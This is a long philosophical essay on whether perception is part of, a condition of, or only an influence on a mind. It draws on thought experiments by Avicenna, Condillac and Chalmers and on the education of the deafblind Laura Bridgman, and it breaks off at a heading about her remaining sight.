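# Are the Senses Essential to a Mind? Evidence from Blindness, Deafness and Deafblindness

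## What it would mean for the senses to be essential

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether perception and bodily sensation are part of what a mind is, or only causes that shape and limit it. The question became a practical one in the late 1830s, when Samuel Gridley Howe, the director of a school for blind children in Boston, began to teach Laura Bridgman, a girl who had been blind and deaf since infancy and had almost no sense of smell. In *Laura Bridgman* (1838), Howe described her as an active, affectionate child who had a sense of property and enjoyed teasing people, although it would seem, he wrote, that with every avenue but touch closed her mind "must be but a blank".

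A year later, in the *Seventh Annual Report Of The Trustees Of The Perkins Institution* (1839), Howe argued that watching Bridgman talk by hand with her playmates refuted "the doctrine, that mind is the result of sensation" better than volumes of learned argument. If humans owed their superiority over animals to their senses, he reasoned, a dog or a monkey ought to have four times the mental power of a girl with only one sense. Howe had some reason to expect what he found. According to an article from the American Federation of Teachers, he accepted the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's conclusion that the mind comes endowed with a range of distinct faculties. The larger problem is that "result" can mean several things. A loaf of bread results from flour, the heat of an oven and the tin that holds the dough, each in a different way.

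### Part, condition or influence

The constitutive claim is that sensing is part of having a mind, as flour is part of a loaf, so without it there would be no mind. The enabling claim is that a mind needs the senses to develop or keep running, but sensing is no part of it, just as a loaf needs the oven's heat but doesn't contain it. The shaping claim is that the senses cause, direct and limit a mind's contents and character. A mind without them would be a different mind, perhaps a much poorer one, but still a mind, just as bread baked without a tin has a different shape but is still bread.

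Shaping is the easiest of these relations to test for, since one can change the tin and see whether the bread changes. To test for an enabling condition, one withholds it and sees whether the thing fails to appear, or stops. Some enabling conditions are needed only while the thing is forming, and others for as long as it lasts. A finished loaf survives the cooling of the oven, but a candle goes out as soon as its oxygen is gone. Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012) draw the same contrast in *The interactive brain hypothesis*, using a jigsaw puzzle. Having once learned to sort the pieces is a historical enabling condition of solving it, and being able to tell shapes and colours apart is a contemporaneous one. They call the lighting in the room contextual, since it affects only how efficiently the solver works.

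Testing for constitution is harder, because removing a part can have the same effect as removing an enabling condition. Bread can't be made without flour, which is part of it, or without an oven, which isn't. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle for NCC research* (Mckilliam, 2024), a paper on how to look for the brain basis of consciousness, takes up a stricter test from the philosopher Carl Craver, called mutual manipulability. An experimenter must be able to change the whole by interfering with the supposed part, and also to change the part by setting the whole to work. Researchers on spatial memory did both with rats. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while the rats ran through familiar mazes, and in other experiments they suppressed the hippocampus and measured the effect on navigation. A car's starter motor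 fails the test. It starts the engine, but pressing the accelerator afterwards doesn't affect the starter motor, so mechanics can treat it as a cause of the engine's running and not as part of the running itself.

Mckilliam grants that the test is fallible. Lighting a candle uses up oxygen, and removing the oxygen puts out the candle, so influence runs in both directions, yet most people would still call the oxygen a background condition. Conversely, the fatty sheath that insulates a nerve fibre seems to be part of the nerve cell, although the cell's firing has no detectable effect on how well the sheath insulates. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate* therefore treats the test as a way of finding a system's parts, not as a definition of being a part.

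One of Mckilliam's examples is a turbocharger, a compressor powered by a car's exhaust that feeds air back to the engine. Plenty of cars run well without one. But in a car that has one, the engine drives the turbocharger and the turbocharger alters the engine's power, so it would be odd to leave it out of an account of how that car works. Sight may likewise be a working part of a sighted person's mind without being necessary for having a mind. The constitutive claim therefore requires both that sensing is part of the mind and that no mind could do without it. Evidence that sighted people use the visual areas of their brains in thinking would support only the first requirement.

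Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between causes and parts is worth drawing. *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, quotes a summary of two such objections. Hurley objects that philosophers rely on the distinction without motivating or explaining it, and Ross and Ladyman object that mature sciences such as physics and economics do not use it. A narrower objection concerns the division into contextual, enabling and constitutive roles, which comes from work on social understanding by De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*. Herschbach argues in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition* that they do not separate these roles clearly.

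These doubts are reasonable in borderline cases, and the candle's oxygen is probably one of them, since the flame consumes it. But even a sceptic can see why the distinction matters for the senses. If sensing only enables a mind, something else might do the same job, as a gas flame can bake bread in place of a wood fire. Nothing could replace sensing, even in principle, if it is part of what a mind is.

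### Each sense, or some sense

The constitutive claim also comes in two strengths. On the each-sense version, every one of the ordinary human senses is part of what having a mind consists in. On the some-sense version, a mind must have at least one sense, and it does not matter which. (Bread needs flour, but either wheat or rye will do.) Writing M for having a mind and S₁ to Sₙ for the various senses, the two versions are:

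- each sense: M requires S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ
- some sense: M requires S₁ or S₂ or … or Sₙ

One person who has a mind but lacks S₁ is enough to refute the each-sense version. Any blind or deaf person with an ordinary mental life is a counterexample, so Bridgman's case isn't needed here. Only a mind with none of the senses on the list would refute the some-sense version.

Separate cases of people who lack one sense do not add up to a refutation of the some-sense version, which holds that a mind needs at least one sense. Blind people show that a mind can do without sight, deaf people show that it can do without hearing, and people who cannot smell show that it can do without smell. But each of these people has other senses in working order, so their cases don't show that a mind can do without all of its senses at once.

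Claims about a particular sense fall between these two. Somebody might hold that touch, or the feeling of one's own body, is essential although sight and hearing are not, and the famous deafblind cases are not evidence against that view. As the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Helen Keller kept touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and she was not born blind or deaf. Howe's count of "but one sense" for Bridgman was too low for the same reason, since a child who feels warmth, pain and the position of her own fingers as she spells has several senses, even if people ordinarily call them all touch.

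Howe's comparison with the dog and the monkey addressed the view that mental power rises and falls with the number of working senses. He had a good case against that view, but none against the view that a mind must sense something.

### Now or earlier, humans or anyone

Chalmers gives the most careful statement of the claim, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. On this thesis, thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. More exactly, it is necessarily true that if a being thinks at a time t, it was able to sense at t or earlier. Each part of this wording reflects a choice that someone could make differently.

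A mind might need the senses only at some point in its history, or for as long as it thinks. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, and Hume traced simple ideas back to earlier impressions. Both views allow that a person could lose every sense and go on thinking with what the senses once supplied. Aristotle's remark that the soul never thinks without an image suggests a continuing requirement, but visual imagery could meet it after the eyes have failed. Chalmers calls such surviving abilities quasi-sensory. Whether the requirement is past or continuing affects which people can serve as evidence. Someone who goes blind at forty cannot be a counterexample to the view that thought needs sight at some time. Only people who never had sight can be, and even loss in infancy leaves a little room for argument, because the person could once see.

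The past-directed version is also hard to reconcile with the constitutive claim, since it is not obvious how an episode of seeing that ended decades ago could be part of a mind today. Adams and Aizawa discuss a similar point about mental images in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They observe that nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but that this is a fact about the history of the images, not about what gives them their content. However, *Attuning to the World*, which defends the view that the conscious mind extends beyond the brain, argues for "diachronic" constitution, in which the parts of a mental process can be spread over time. Without some such theory, a requirement of past sensing is most naturally understood as an enabling condition, like the oven.

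The thesis is also about having sensory access, meaning a working channel of perception or bodily feeling, whether or not it is in use. A person who is asleep, or awake in a dark and silent room, still has this access, so an hour without stimulation does not test the thesis.

The thesis may also apply only to humans or to every possible thinker. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it for humans but rejected it for thinkers in general, because they held that angels could think without senses. One human who thought without ever having been able to sense would refute both versions. But no number of humans who needed their senses could establish the version about every possible thinker, because they might need them for reasons peculiar to human biology.

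### Mind, concepts and personality

The thesis also needs to specify what the senses are essential to. It may concern having a mind at all, in the sense of being able to judge, wonder, believe and want, or it may concern having particular concepts. Concept empiricism is the view that concepts are built from sensory experience. Its strong form holds that all concepts are built this way, and its weak form holds that some are. This is easy to believe of the concept of red but much harder to believe of the concept of two. A person could lack the ordinary concept of red, and many others like it, and still have a mind in every other respect.

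Personality, the lasting organisation of a person's character, values, attachments, memory and sense of self, is a further matter. Howe reported that at nine Bridgman knew no more language than a child of three, but that her "moral nature", by which he meant her affections and her sense of propriety and of right, seemed to him as well developed as that of other children. His report calls for some caution, since the editors who republished his 1838 account warn that he wrote selectively and almost always favourably. Still, the possibility he describes is coherent, so a finding about someone's vocabulary or knowledge is not automatically a finding about her personality.

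Personality can also change a great deal without ceasing to exist. When friends say a man became a different person after he lost his hearing, they normally mean that he grew withdrawn or short-tempered. Such a change is evidence that the senses shape personality, but it doesn't show that they are essential to it. Bereavement and emigration can change people just as much, and no one concludes from this that where someone lives is part of their character.

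### What counts as sensing

Chalmers finds three elements in the ordinary notion of a sense. Senses bring in input from the outside world. They involve a rich kind of experience, such as the look of a colour. They also represent things in a picture-like or analogue form, which varies with the thing represented as a map varies with the land. Seeing a tree involves all three, but any of them can be missing. Visual imagery needs no present input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor need not represent anything in a picture-like way.

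He counts any one of the strands as enough. This makes the sense-thought thesis easier for a thinker to satisfy and therefore harder to refute, which is fair because he means to argue against it. He also counts the bodily senses but leaves out introspection, at least at first. Bodily sensation here covers touch, pain, temperature, the sense of limb position (proprioception) and the sense of the body's inner state, such as hunger or a racing heart (interoception). A definition limited to the traditional five senses would make mental life without sensation look much more common than it is.

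In most human cases, a person lacks only part of what this full notion of sensing covers. A man who loses his eyes in an accident loses visual input but may keep visual imagery for years. If he does, he has not lost everything visual by Chalmers's standard. A person blind from birth typically lacks both visual input and visual experience.

The claim that the senses are essential is also ambiguous about where in the body sensing happens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *4E Cognition* calls a mental capacity weakly embodied if it consists at least partly in brain activity typical of sensing and movement, and strongly embodied if it consists at least partly in features of the body outside the brain. Blindness caused by eye damage leaves most of the brain as it was, so a defender of weak embodiment can accept every report of a flourishing blind mind and still maintain that thinking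 uses brain tissue normally used for perception.

### From dependence to constitution

These claims often appear together in the literature on embodied cognition, a family of theories on which thinking depends deeply on the body beyond the brain. In its 2015 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) defined cognition as embodied when the body plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role", which covers both the causal and the constitutive claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* makes a different claim, that embodiment is a necessary condition of cognition. Adams (2010), in *Embodied cognition*, states the disagreement more sharply. On the traditional view, the senses inform the cognitive system and are causally related to it, while on embodied views the relation is constitutive, "not just causal".

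One thing can depend causally on another without the other being part of it. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake of inferring constitution from causal dependence the coupling-constitution fallacy. They are arguing against the theory that a notebook in constant use becomes part of its owner's memory. In one of their examples, nerves make a muscle contract by releasing a chemical signal, but the nerves are not part of the muscle and the release of the signal is not part of the contraction. Similarly, a person's thoughts may depend on her eyes at every waking moment without her eyes, or her seeing, being part of her thinking.

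Showing that a mind needs the senses does not show that they are part of it either. Every human being so far has needed a mother to exist, but nobody is partly made of a mother's continuing presence. This distinction matters most for the one human case that could test the some-sense version. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked all functioning senses, including bodily ones, from birth. He thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think, given ordinary biology and present medicine. If he is right, the outcome would leave at least two explanations open, because the constitutive claim and the enabling claim both predict it. A mind that survives the loss of a sense, by contrast, can refute a claim outright.

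The table applies this to the kinds of case for which there is, or might be, evidence. It assumes that the sense or ability was missing from birth, because a later loss tests only whether a mind needs it to continue once it has developed. Language has its own row because many deaf children grow up without full access to any language, spoken or signed, and observers can easily mistake the effects of this for effects of deafness itself.

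| What is missing | A preserved mind would count against | A changed mind would support |
|---|---|---|
| One sense, such as sight | The constitutive and enabling claims for that sense, and so the each-sense version | The shaping claim for that sense |
| Two senses, such as sight and hearing | The claim that a mind needs at least one of the two | The shaping claim for the pair, unless isolation or lack of language explains the change |
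| Language, with most senses intact | The claim that a mind needs language; no claim about the senses | The claim that language shapes a mind |
| Bodily feeling, in whole or part | The constitutive and enabling claims for the feeling that is missing | The shaping claim for bodily sensation |
| All senses, bodily ones included | The some-sense version, in both its constitutive and its enabling form | The shaping claim for the senses as a whole; a mind that never appeared would fit the enabling and constitutive claims equally well |

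## Arguments about a mind with no senses at all

Nobody has observed a human being who lacked every sense from birth, so philosophers have had to imagine one. The oldest well-known thought experiment of this kind comes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina), who described it around 1027 in the part of his encyclopedia *The Healing* on the soul.

### Avicenna's floating man

Avicenna asks the reader to imagine being created all at once, fully formed, with his eyes covered. He floats in air or empty space and feels no current against his skin, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch. In a second version, he also hears nothing. Avicenna says in *Selections on the Floating Man* that this man would not doubt that he existed, though he would not affirm the existence of his limbs, heart or brain, or of anything external. He would affirm his self "without affirming for it length,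 breadth and depth". If he could imagine a hand, he would not think it was part of himself.

Avicenna concluded that the soul is not the body, because what the floating man affirms must be different from what he does not affirm. Many readers have thought this a fallacy. Someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man can affirm that Cicero existed without affirming that Tully did. Likewise, the floating man might be aware of his body, or some part of it, without knowing that this is what he is aware of. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, defend a narrower reading. Avicenna held that anyone who grasps the essence of a thing can tell which features belong to it, as someone who understands what a triangle is can see that its sides need not be equal. If the floating man grasps his own essence and finds no body in it, the body is not part of that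 essence. This reading makes the argument valid, but it assumes that a man who has existed for only a moment has a very complete understanding of his own nature.

The claim that the man is aware of himself matters more to the question of whether thinking requires sensing than the step from self to soul does. Chalmers mentions a later writer, Matthew of Aquasparta, who used the case to argue only that self-consciousness does not need sensory knowledge. But the argument takes the man's self-awareness as a premise, and, as Adamson and Benevich point out, Avicenna does not try to prove it in this passage. He expects a perceptive reader to see that it is true, and says that others will need prodding.

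Even if we grant the premise, the man still has senses that he is not using. He could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and his hands would feel each other if they touched. Chalmers adds that he may well feel the position of his limbs and the internal state of his body, and may have mental images. His thinking might also depend on the senses he is not using, since the ability to see rests on brain tissue that thinking might draw on even while his eyes are covered. The man is also imagined as fully formed from the start, so his case has no bearing on whether a mind needs senses while it develops.

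### Condillac's statue

In 1754 the French philosopher and priest Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, in *Traité des sensations* (1984 edition), described a statue with the inner organisation of a human being and a mind without ideas. Its marble surface blocks all its senses, which Condillac opens as he chooses. (He credited much of the plan to a friend who had died, Mademoiselle Ferrand.) He begins with smell because it seems to contribute least to human knowledge. If smell alone can produce a mind, the richer senses should easily be enough to produce one too.

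Condillac holds a rose to the statue. An onlooker sees a statue smelling a rose, but the statue takes itself to be only the smell, since it knows of nothing else it could be. The smell occupies its whole capacity for feeling, and this is all Condillac means by attention. The statue can enjoy a smell or suffer from it, but it can't yet want anything, because it has no idea that its state could change.

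When a violet replaces the rose, memory of the first smell lets the statue compare the two, judge that they differ, and want the more pleasant one back. From many pleasant and unpleasant smells it forms abstract ideas of contentment and discontent. It acquires the numbers one, two and three by recalling that many separate states, but beyond three it perceives only an indefinite multitude, because larger numbers require signs. Once it has repeatedly smelled jonquil, rose and violet in that order, the jonquil leads it to expect the other two, which gives it an idea of the future. It has no idea of death and feels as if it had always existed.

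Condillac's statue discovers the outside world through touch. When it lays a hand on its own body, it feels solidity in both the hand and the part it touches. When it touches something else, it feels solidity only in the hand, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, the absence of the second sensation leads it to judge that another solid thing exists.

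Condillac concludes that judgement, reflection, desire and passion are all transformed sensation. This is nearly the purest form of the constitutive claim, but it applies to sensations and not to sense organs. He held that sensations are states of the soul, and that the organs only provide the occasion for them and are not part of what the mind is made of. He thought the soul was immaterial and had come to depend on the body only after the Fall of Adam and Eve.

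Condillac argues that if sensation is enough to produce a mind, there is no need to suppose that nature gave the soul its faculties directly. This argument from economy has a gap, because it describes one way of building a mind and leaves open whether there are others. It is also doubtful that sensation alone is enough. Smelling a violet while the smell of a rose lingers is different from judging that the two smells differ. An opponent can say that the statue was able to compare all along and only lacked anything to compare. Condillac cannot accept this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he went further than John Locke and rejected inborn abilities as well as inborn ideas.

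Condillac also considers what happens when the smells stop. He thinks a statue left with only the memory of a smell begins to lose the feeling that it exists, and that this feeling gradually disappears when the statue stops remembering. Avicenna's man, who feels nothing at all, is still certain that he exists. Neither philosopher could check his answer. Each reported what seemed obvious when he imagined himself in that position, and since they reached opposite answers, neither report is strong evidence.

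### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers removes what Avicenna left in place. A pure thinker, by his definition, is a being that can think but has never been able to sense, and that lacks even imagery. He supposes at first that it thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. His argument then has three steps:

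1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least on first consideration.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, unless something defeats either the claim that it is conceivable or the step from there to its possibility.
3. Nothing does, so pure thinkers are possible.

The second step allows for cases such as water. Before modern chemistry, a person could have conceived of water without hydrogen, but water without hydrogen was never possible, because being H₂O is what makes something water. Thinking might have a hidden essence too. Suppose scientists found that all human thinking involves an underlying state that requires the capacity to sense. They might then identify thinking with that state. On this view, a Martian who reasoned well without that state would not be thinking but doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so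 tied to human beings. He argues that a Martian who meets every requirement of the concept is thinking, and that even if "thinking" were the wrong word, schminking would be just as good as thinking.

He considers five theories that might supply a hidden essence. In reply, he distinguishes a strong form of each theory, about all thinking, from a weak form, about some thinking. He argues that only the strong forms would rule out a pure thinker, and that the usual arguments support only the weak ones.

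Externalism is the view that what people think about depends partly on their surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When its inhabitants use the word "water", they are thinking about that other liquid. Tyler Burge argued that a person can have almost any concept by relying on how other people in their community use words. Chalmers accepts that some thoughts depend on the world in these ways, but sees no reason why a being that relies on nobody else's usage could not think that two and two are four.

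The theory of the extended mind, which counts tools such as notebooks as parts of some people's thinking, gives no stronger reason to reject the possibility of a mind without senses. Chalmers and Andy Clark, who originated the theory, argue for it by likening the use of a notebook to ordinary remembering, so their argument assumes that some thinking happens without tools. The remaining three theories concern perception, the body and movement, and they have more serious defenders.

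### Concepts as re-used perception

Strong concept empiricism would rule out pure thinkers if it held for every possible thinker, because a being that had never perceived anything would have no concepts. Chalmers names the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz as its leading defenders. On Barsalou's theory, people attend to selected aspects of what they perceive and do, store them, and later recombine them as needed. Thinking about a dog partly re-runs the experience of seeing, hearing and stroking dogs. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, stress that this involves more than replaying old scenes, since people can think about a dragon without having seen one. The rival theory is that concepts are amodal, meaning they are stored in a format that belongs to no particular sense.

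An empiricist can challenge Chalmers on his own example. A person's thought of two is connected in some way to pairs of things she has seen, touched or heard, and Condillac's statue shows how even a very limited sense might provide that connection. A pure thinker has no such history, so the empiricist may ask what makes one of its inner symbols a thought about two rather than a meaningless mark. Chalmers answers that abstract concepts get their content largely from their role in reasoning. On this view, a symbol that combines with others just as two does, in every sum and proof, is a symbol for two. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, where most of what there is to know is how numbers relate to each other, but it would be a much weaker answer for a concept like red.

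The experimental evidence is less decisive than it may seem. In one common experiment, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky and then see a picture. They typically recognise an eagle faster with its wings outstretched than with them closed, as if they had already pictured it flying. But Ostarek and Bottini point out that an amodal system could produce the same result. The sentence would activate information about the bird's shape, which would make the matching picture easier to process.

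Cases of missing experience are more informative, but they too have a limit. People born without hands follow other people's hand actions with their eyes and understand them about as well as anyone else, although one study found that their short-term memory for actions was weaker. They evidently do not need to re-run hand movements of their own to understand these actions. However, they have seen other people's hands, so the results do not test the broader claim that understanding requires re-running some kind of experience. Ostarek and Bottini separate three possibilities that researchers often blur: re-running perceptual experience may be necessary for thinking, may help without being necessary, or may not help at all. A deficit that leaves other senses working cannot rule out the first possibility.

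Chalmers thinks current research favours a mixed view, in which sensory and amodal representations both play central roles and amodal ones dominate in mathematics. This supports weak concept empiricism. He adds that even if every human concept were sensory, this would do little to show that other thinkers could not have non-sensory ones, and that Barsalou himself allows for non-human systems with amodal concepts. This second point is more secure than the first, because the research on human concepts is still disputed.

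### Bodies and movement

The last two theories hold that thinking consists partly of bodily processes or movement. Enactivists, who treat perceiving as a skilled activity, offer the most developed version. In *Action in Perception* (2004), the philosopher Alva Noë argues that seeing depends on practical knowledge of how things would look if one moved. A person sees a tomato as whole and round, although only its front faces her, because she knows how the view would change if she walked around it. An enactivist who adds that thinking grows out of these same skills can argue that a pure thinker is impossible because it would lack them.

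Adams and Aizawa regard many arguments of this kind as examples of what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Ned Block made a similar objection in a review of Noë's book. He accepts that moving one's eyes and body changes what one experiences, but argues that the experience itself may consist entirely in what happens in the brain. Dreams seem to support him, because a sleeper can have vivid visual experiences with her eyes closed and her body still.

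Enactivists reply that this assumes the point in dispute. Nobody has shown that a brain cut off from its body and surroundings would have the same experiences as one connected to them. Noë suggests that dreams tend to be less detailed and less stable than waking sight, as one would expect if the world helps to keep waking experience detailed and stable. Enactivists also object to the idea of a cause that acts once and then has no further effect. Where a person looks continually affects what she sees, which in turn affects where she looks next.

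The reply is somewhat persuasive about perceiving, because eye movements can reasonably be considered a working part of seeing by the test of mutual manipulability. But Noë's central claim is about what perceiving consists in, so to rule out a pure thinker, an enactivist must also show that all thinking is a kind of perceiving or moving. A person who works out in her head that 91 is divisible by 7 does not appear to be doing either. Chalmers allows that arithmetic may involve mental action, but he finds it much less plausible that arithmetic requires the capacity to move a body.

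### What conceivability can establish

If none of the five theories succeeds, the argument shows that the ordinary concept of thinking does not include sensing, and it puts the burden of proof on those who think the two are inseparable. This result is useful but modest, because the argument cannot rule out a hidden essence that nobody has thought of yet, and Chalmers says his replies are "far from conclusive". The old objection to Avicenna also applies here. People can think of water without thinking of hydrogen, even though water cannot exist without it. Likewise, being able to think of thinking without thinking of sensing does not by itself show that thinking can exist without sensing.

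The first step is also open to doubt. A reader who tries to imagine proving a theorem will probably hear words in an inner voice or picture figures, and both are imagery, which a pure thinker lacks. Chalmers stipulates that the imagery is absent, but conceiving of what remains is harder than stating that stipulation. A defender can answer that people can conceive of things they can't picture, since they understand what a thousand-sided shape is without being able to picture one distinctly. This answer is probably right, but it makes the first step a claim that the description of a pure thinker contains no contradiction, and many impossible things have descriptions in which no one has yet found a contradiction.

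Most importantly, the argument is not about human beings. A pure thinker could be possible even if, as Chalmers himself expects, a person born without any senses would never come to think. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that no human mind can develop without the senses.

### What a pure thinker would lack

Chalmers also concludes that such a being could think about more than arithmetic, but much less than ordinary people do.

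| Subject | What a pure thinker could grasp | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Sums and proofs in arithmetic | Perhaps those parts of geometry that rely on spatial thinking |
| Itself | "I think, therefore I am"; judging and deciding | Any feeling of having a body |
| The world | Cause, law, chance and truth; that something causes its thoughts; that some quantities are related by some law | Thoughts that depend on contact with a particular person or substance; "this" and "that" for things in view |
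| Colour, sound and pain | At most, how such qualities relate to one another | A full concept of red, loud or painful |
| Bodily action | Something of its structure, in theory | A full concept of walking or dancing; knowing how to ride a bicycle |
| Space and time | Space as mathematics describes it; perhaps time | Space as perception presents it |

Whether the being could have an idea of time depends on whether it can introspect. If it can, the succession of its own thoughts might give it the idea of duration, much as a succession of smells did for Condillac's statue. It could even develop a small science of what causes its thoughts. Without introspection, it could still form hypotheses about the world but would have little evidence for them. Chalmers calls pure thinkers "largely structuralist", meaning that they could know how things outside their own minds relate to one another, but not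 what it is like to perceive them.

Chalmers explains the gap with Mary, a scientist whom the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. Most people feel that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue that the physical facts are not all the facts. Chalmers uses it only as an example of someone who has a concept incompletely. Before she leaves, Mary can talk accurately about red because she knows its place among the other colours and shares the word with people who have seen it. A solitary pure thinker has only the first of these resources. It could borrow concepts from other people only if it also used language, which would change the case considerably. Mary can also see and hear inside her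 room, so her story shows that a thinker can lack one quality of experience and still think very well, but not that it could lack them all.

The philosopher Catherine Wilson gives a bleaker account of thought without sensation, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Descartes believed that the soul could survive the body, and Wilson writes what she thinks he should have told his readers about such a soul. It would feel no pleasure or pain, see no colours, hear no sounds and remember no events of its past life. People would be "almost nothing" after death, capable at most of imageless thought and intellectual memory. The soul she describes has lost its brain as well as its senses, so it is not exactly comparable to a pure thinker. Chalmers replies that a being able to do mathematics and speculate about the causes of its thoughts would be more than almost nothing. Since Wilson allows for imageless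 thought, they disagree mainly about how much such a mind would amount to, rather than whether it could exist.

She has the stronger case if the question is about personality. Nearly everything she takes away belongs to a person's character and history, while most of what Chalmers keeps belongs to reasoning. A pure thinker could judge that some other thinker exists, but it could hardly be attached to anyone in particular, because without contact it has no way to think of a particular individual. It is also unclear why it would care about anything. In Condillac's statue, pleasure and pain drive every mental operation, and without them the statue would have no reason to prefer one state to another. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel's imaginary mathematical genius, Zoe, is close to a pure thinker. She has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotion, though she had sensory experience in the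 past. Perhaps a pure thinker could still develop a limited character if it came to want solutions to some problems more than others and stuck to its decisions. But the ability to prove theorems doesn't bring wants or loyalties with it, so showing that pure thinkers are possible would not show that any of them could have a personality.

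## Laura Bridgman, Helen Keller and other deafblind people

Deafblind people come about as close as anyone to the beings in these thought experiments, though all the well-documented ones could feel and most could also taste and smell. Laura Bridgman grew up on a farm near Hanover, New Hampshire. Just after her second birthday, when she was starting to talk, scarlet fever killed her two older sisters and took away her hearing, most of her sight and much of her smell and taste. The New York Review of Books, in a review of two books about her, recounts that for a short time after she recovered she would cry out "dark, dark", and then she lost her speech.

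### How Bridgman learned language

The best evidence of what Bridgman was like before anyone taught her a language is a letter by Reuben Mussey, a professor of anatomy and surgery at Dartmouth College. He visited her in April 1837, when she was seven, six months before she left for Howe's school. The letter appears in the introduction to *Life and Education of Laura Dewey Bridgman* (1878) by Lamson, one of her later teachers. Bridgman set the family's table with the right number of places and always gave her small brother his own plate, knife and fork. She knitted, sewed, shared her fruit with her brothers and knew every piece of her mother's clothing. Mussey handed her a silver pencil case, the first she had held, and she soon worked out how to unscrew it and put it back together. Her parents could manage her with a few taps and caresses that meant approval, warning, anger or consent, but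 these signals fell far short of a language.

Howe began by pasting labels in raised letters on common things such as a knife, a spoon and a book. Bridgman felt each object and its label together. He then gave her the same words on loose pieces of paper, and she learned to match each one to its object. When she got the word "key" and found no key on the table, she groped her way to the door and laid the paper on the key there.

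So far Bridgman had treated each word as a single shape. Howe describes the next step in *Laura Bridgman's Early Education*. She received metal types, each with one letter on its end, and learned to arrange them into words in a small frame. If her teacher touched her ear, she would spell "ear" and then hold the letters against her ear to show that she had understood. Finally, she learned the manual alphabet, in which each letter is a position of the fingers. She would feel her teacher's hand form the letters of "pencil", for example, and then form them herself. After four months she knew the names of things, but no words yet for qualities or feelings.

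Howe wrote that account while the lessons were going on, and in it Bridgman learns quickly. By 1857 he was describing months without success. He said she had seemed to be under water while her teachers dangled a line above her until she seized it. The two accounts are compatible if her early matching of labels was mere imitation, as he came to think. But the later one also suited his belief that she had always had a complete mind but no way to express it.

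Bridgman went beyond imitation. Howe's 1840 report says that when she learned the word "alone", she took it to mean "al-one" and announced that she wanted to "go al-two" with another girl. She asked why "tac" would not do as well as "cat" for the animal. She had learned that a bachelor is a man without a wife, and she knew one who smoked, so she defined a bachelor as someone who has no wife and smokes a pipe. Her mistakes are better evidence of thought than her correct answers because no one would have taught her to make them.

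Howe reported in 1839 that Bridgman also spelled words on her fingers and held imaginary conversations when she was alone. If her right hand made a mistake, she struck it with her left, as her teacher would have done, and if the word was correct she patted her own head. Sometimes she misspelled a word on purpose with her left hand, laughed, and corrected it with her right. At the time, she had only a three-year-old's command of language.

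Her jokes on other people were rougher. In 1840 she was sitting on the end of a rocking horse with two blind girls when she slid off just as they were highest, and they fell. She shook with laughter until she felt that one of them was hurt. Then she comforted the hurt girl and seems to have apologised to the other by spelling "wrong". She could also be unkind. She helped a new pupil for some weeks, decided that the girl was stupid, and then avoided her and blamed her for every broken chair in the house.

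### What Howe's argument proved

Howe was opposing a view found in English law. Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard account of that law, classed a person born deaf, dumb and blind with idiots, as "wanting all those senses which furnish the human mind with ideas". Bridgman was not born that way, but by the age of seven she could learn only through touch and a little taste and smell. By Blackstone's reasoning she should have had very little understanding, but she had plenty. To that extent, Howe was right that she refuted the doctrine "that mind is the result of sensation".

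The case of Julia Brace, another deafblind girl, supports his point about the dog and the monkey with a comparison between two humans. Brace lost her sight and hearing at four years and five months, when she could already read words of two syllables. She could pick out her own clothes by smell from a pile belonging to more than 130 people. She had more senses than Bridgman and had seen and heard for more than twice as long, yet Howe wrote in 1838 that she had failed to learn written signs for objects. However, Brace was eighteen when she entered the asylum at Hartford, while Bridgman was seven when Howe took her in. Age, teaching and curiosity probably mattered more than the number of senses.

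None of this counts against the more careful theories of how sensation makes a mind. Locke held that ideas come from sensation and also from the mind's reflection on what it does with them, so he could attribute the gap between a girl and a monkey to reflection. It counts even less against Condillac, who imagined a statue that acquired a mind through smell alone. A lively child who knew the world by touch is roughly what he would have predicted.

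Howe also passed over Bridgman's first two years. In 1848 John Kitto, a biblical scholar who had lost his hearing as a child, objected that she had taken in a vast number of ideas through her eyes and ears before her illness and could draw on them for the rest of her life. Mussey thought she probably remembered no sights or sounds. Both may be right, since a child can forget every particular sight and sound but keep what she learned from them about objects, distances and people.

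A case that Howe came across in England gives some evidence for Kitto's view. *The Genesis of Ideas In the Blind Deaf Mute* describes a woman of twenty-three in a workhouse who had probably lost her sight and hearing to smallpox at four, and who later regained partial sight. In six lessons she learned twenty words and the whole alphabet. Howe judged that she learned more in two hours than Bridgman had in two weeks. Her partial sight and her age may have helped her, but four years of hearing people talk would also be a natural explanation.

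### Her remaining sight, and her brain

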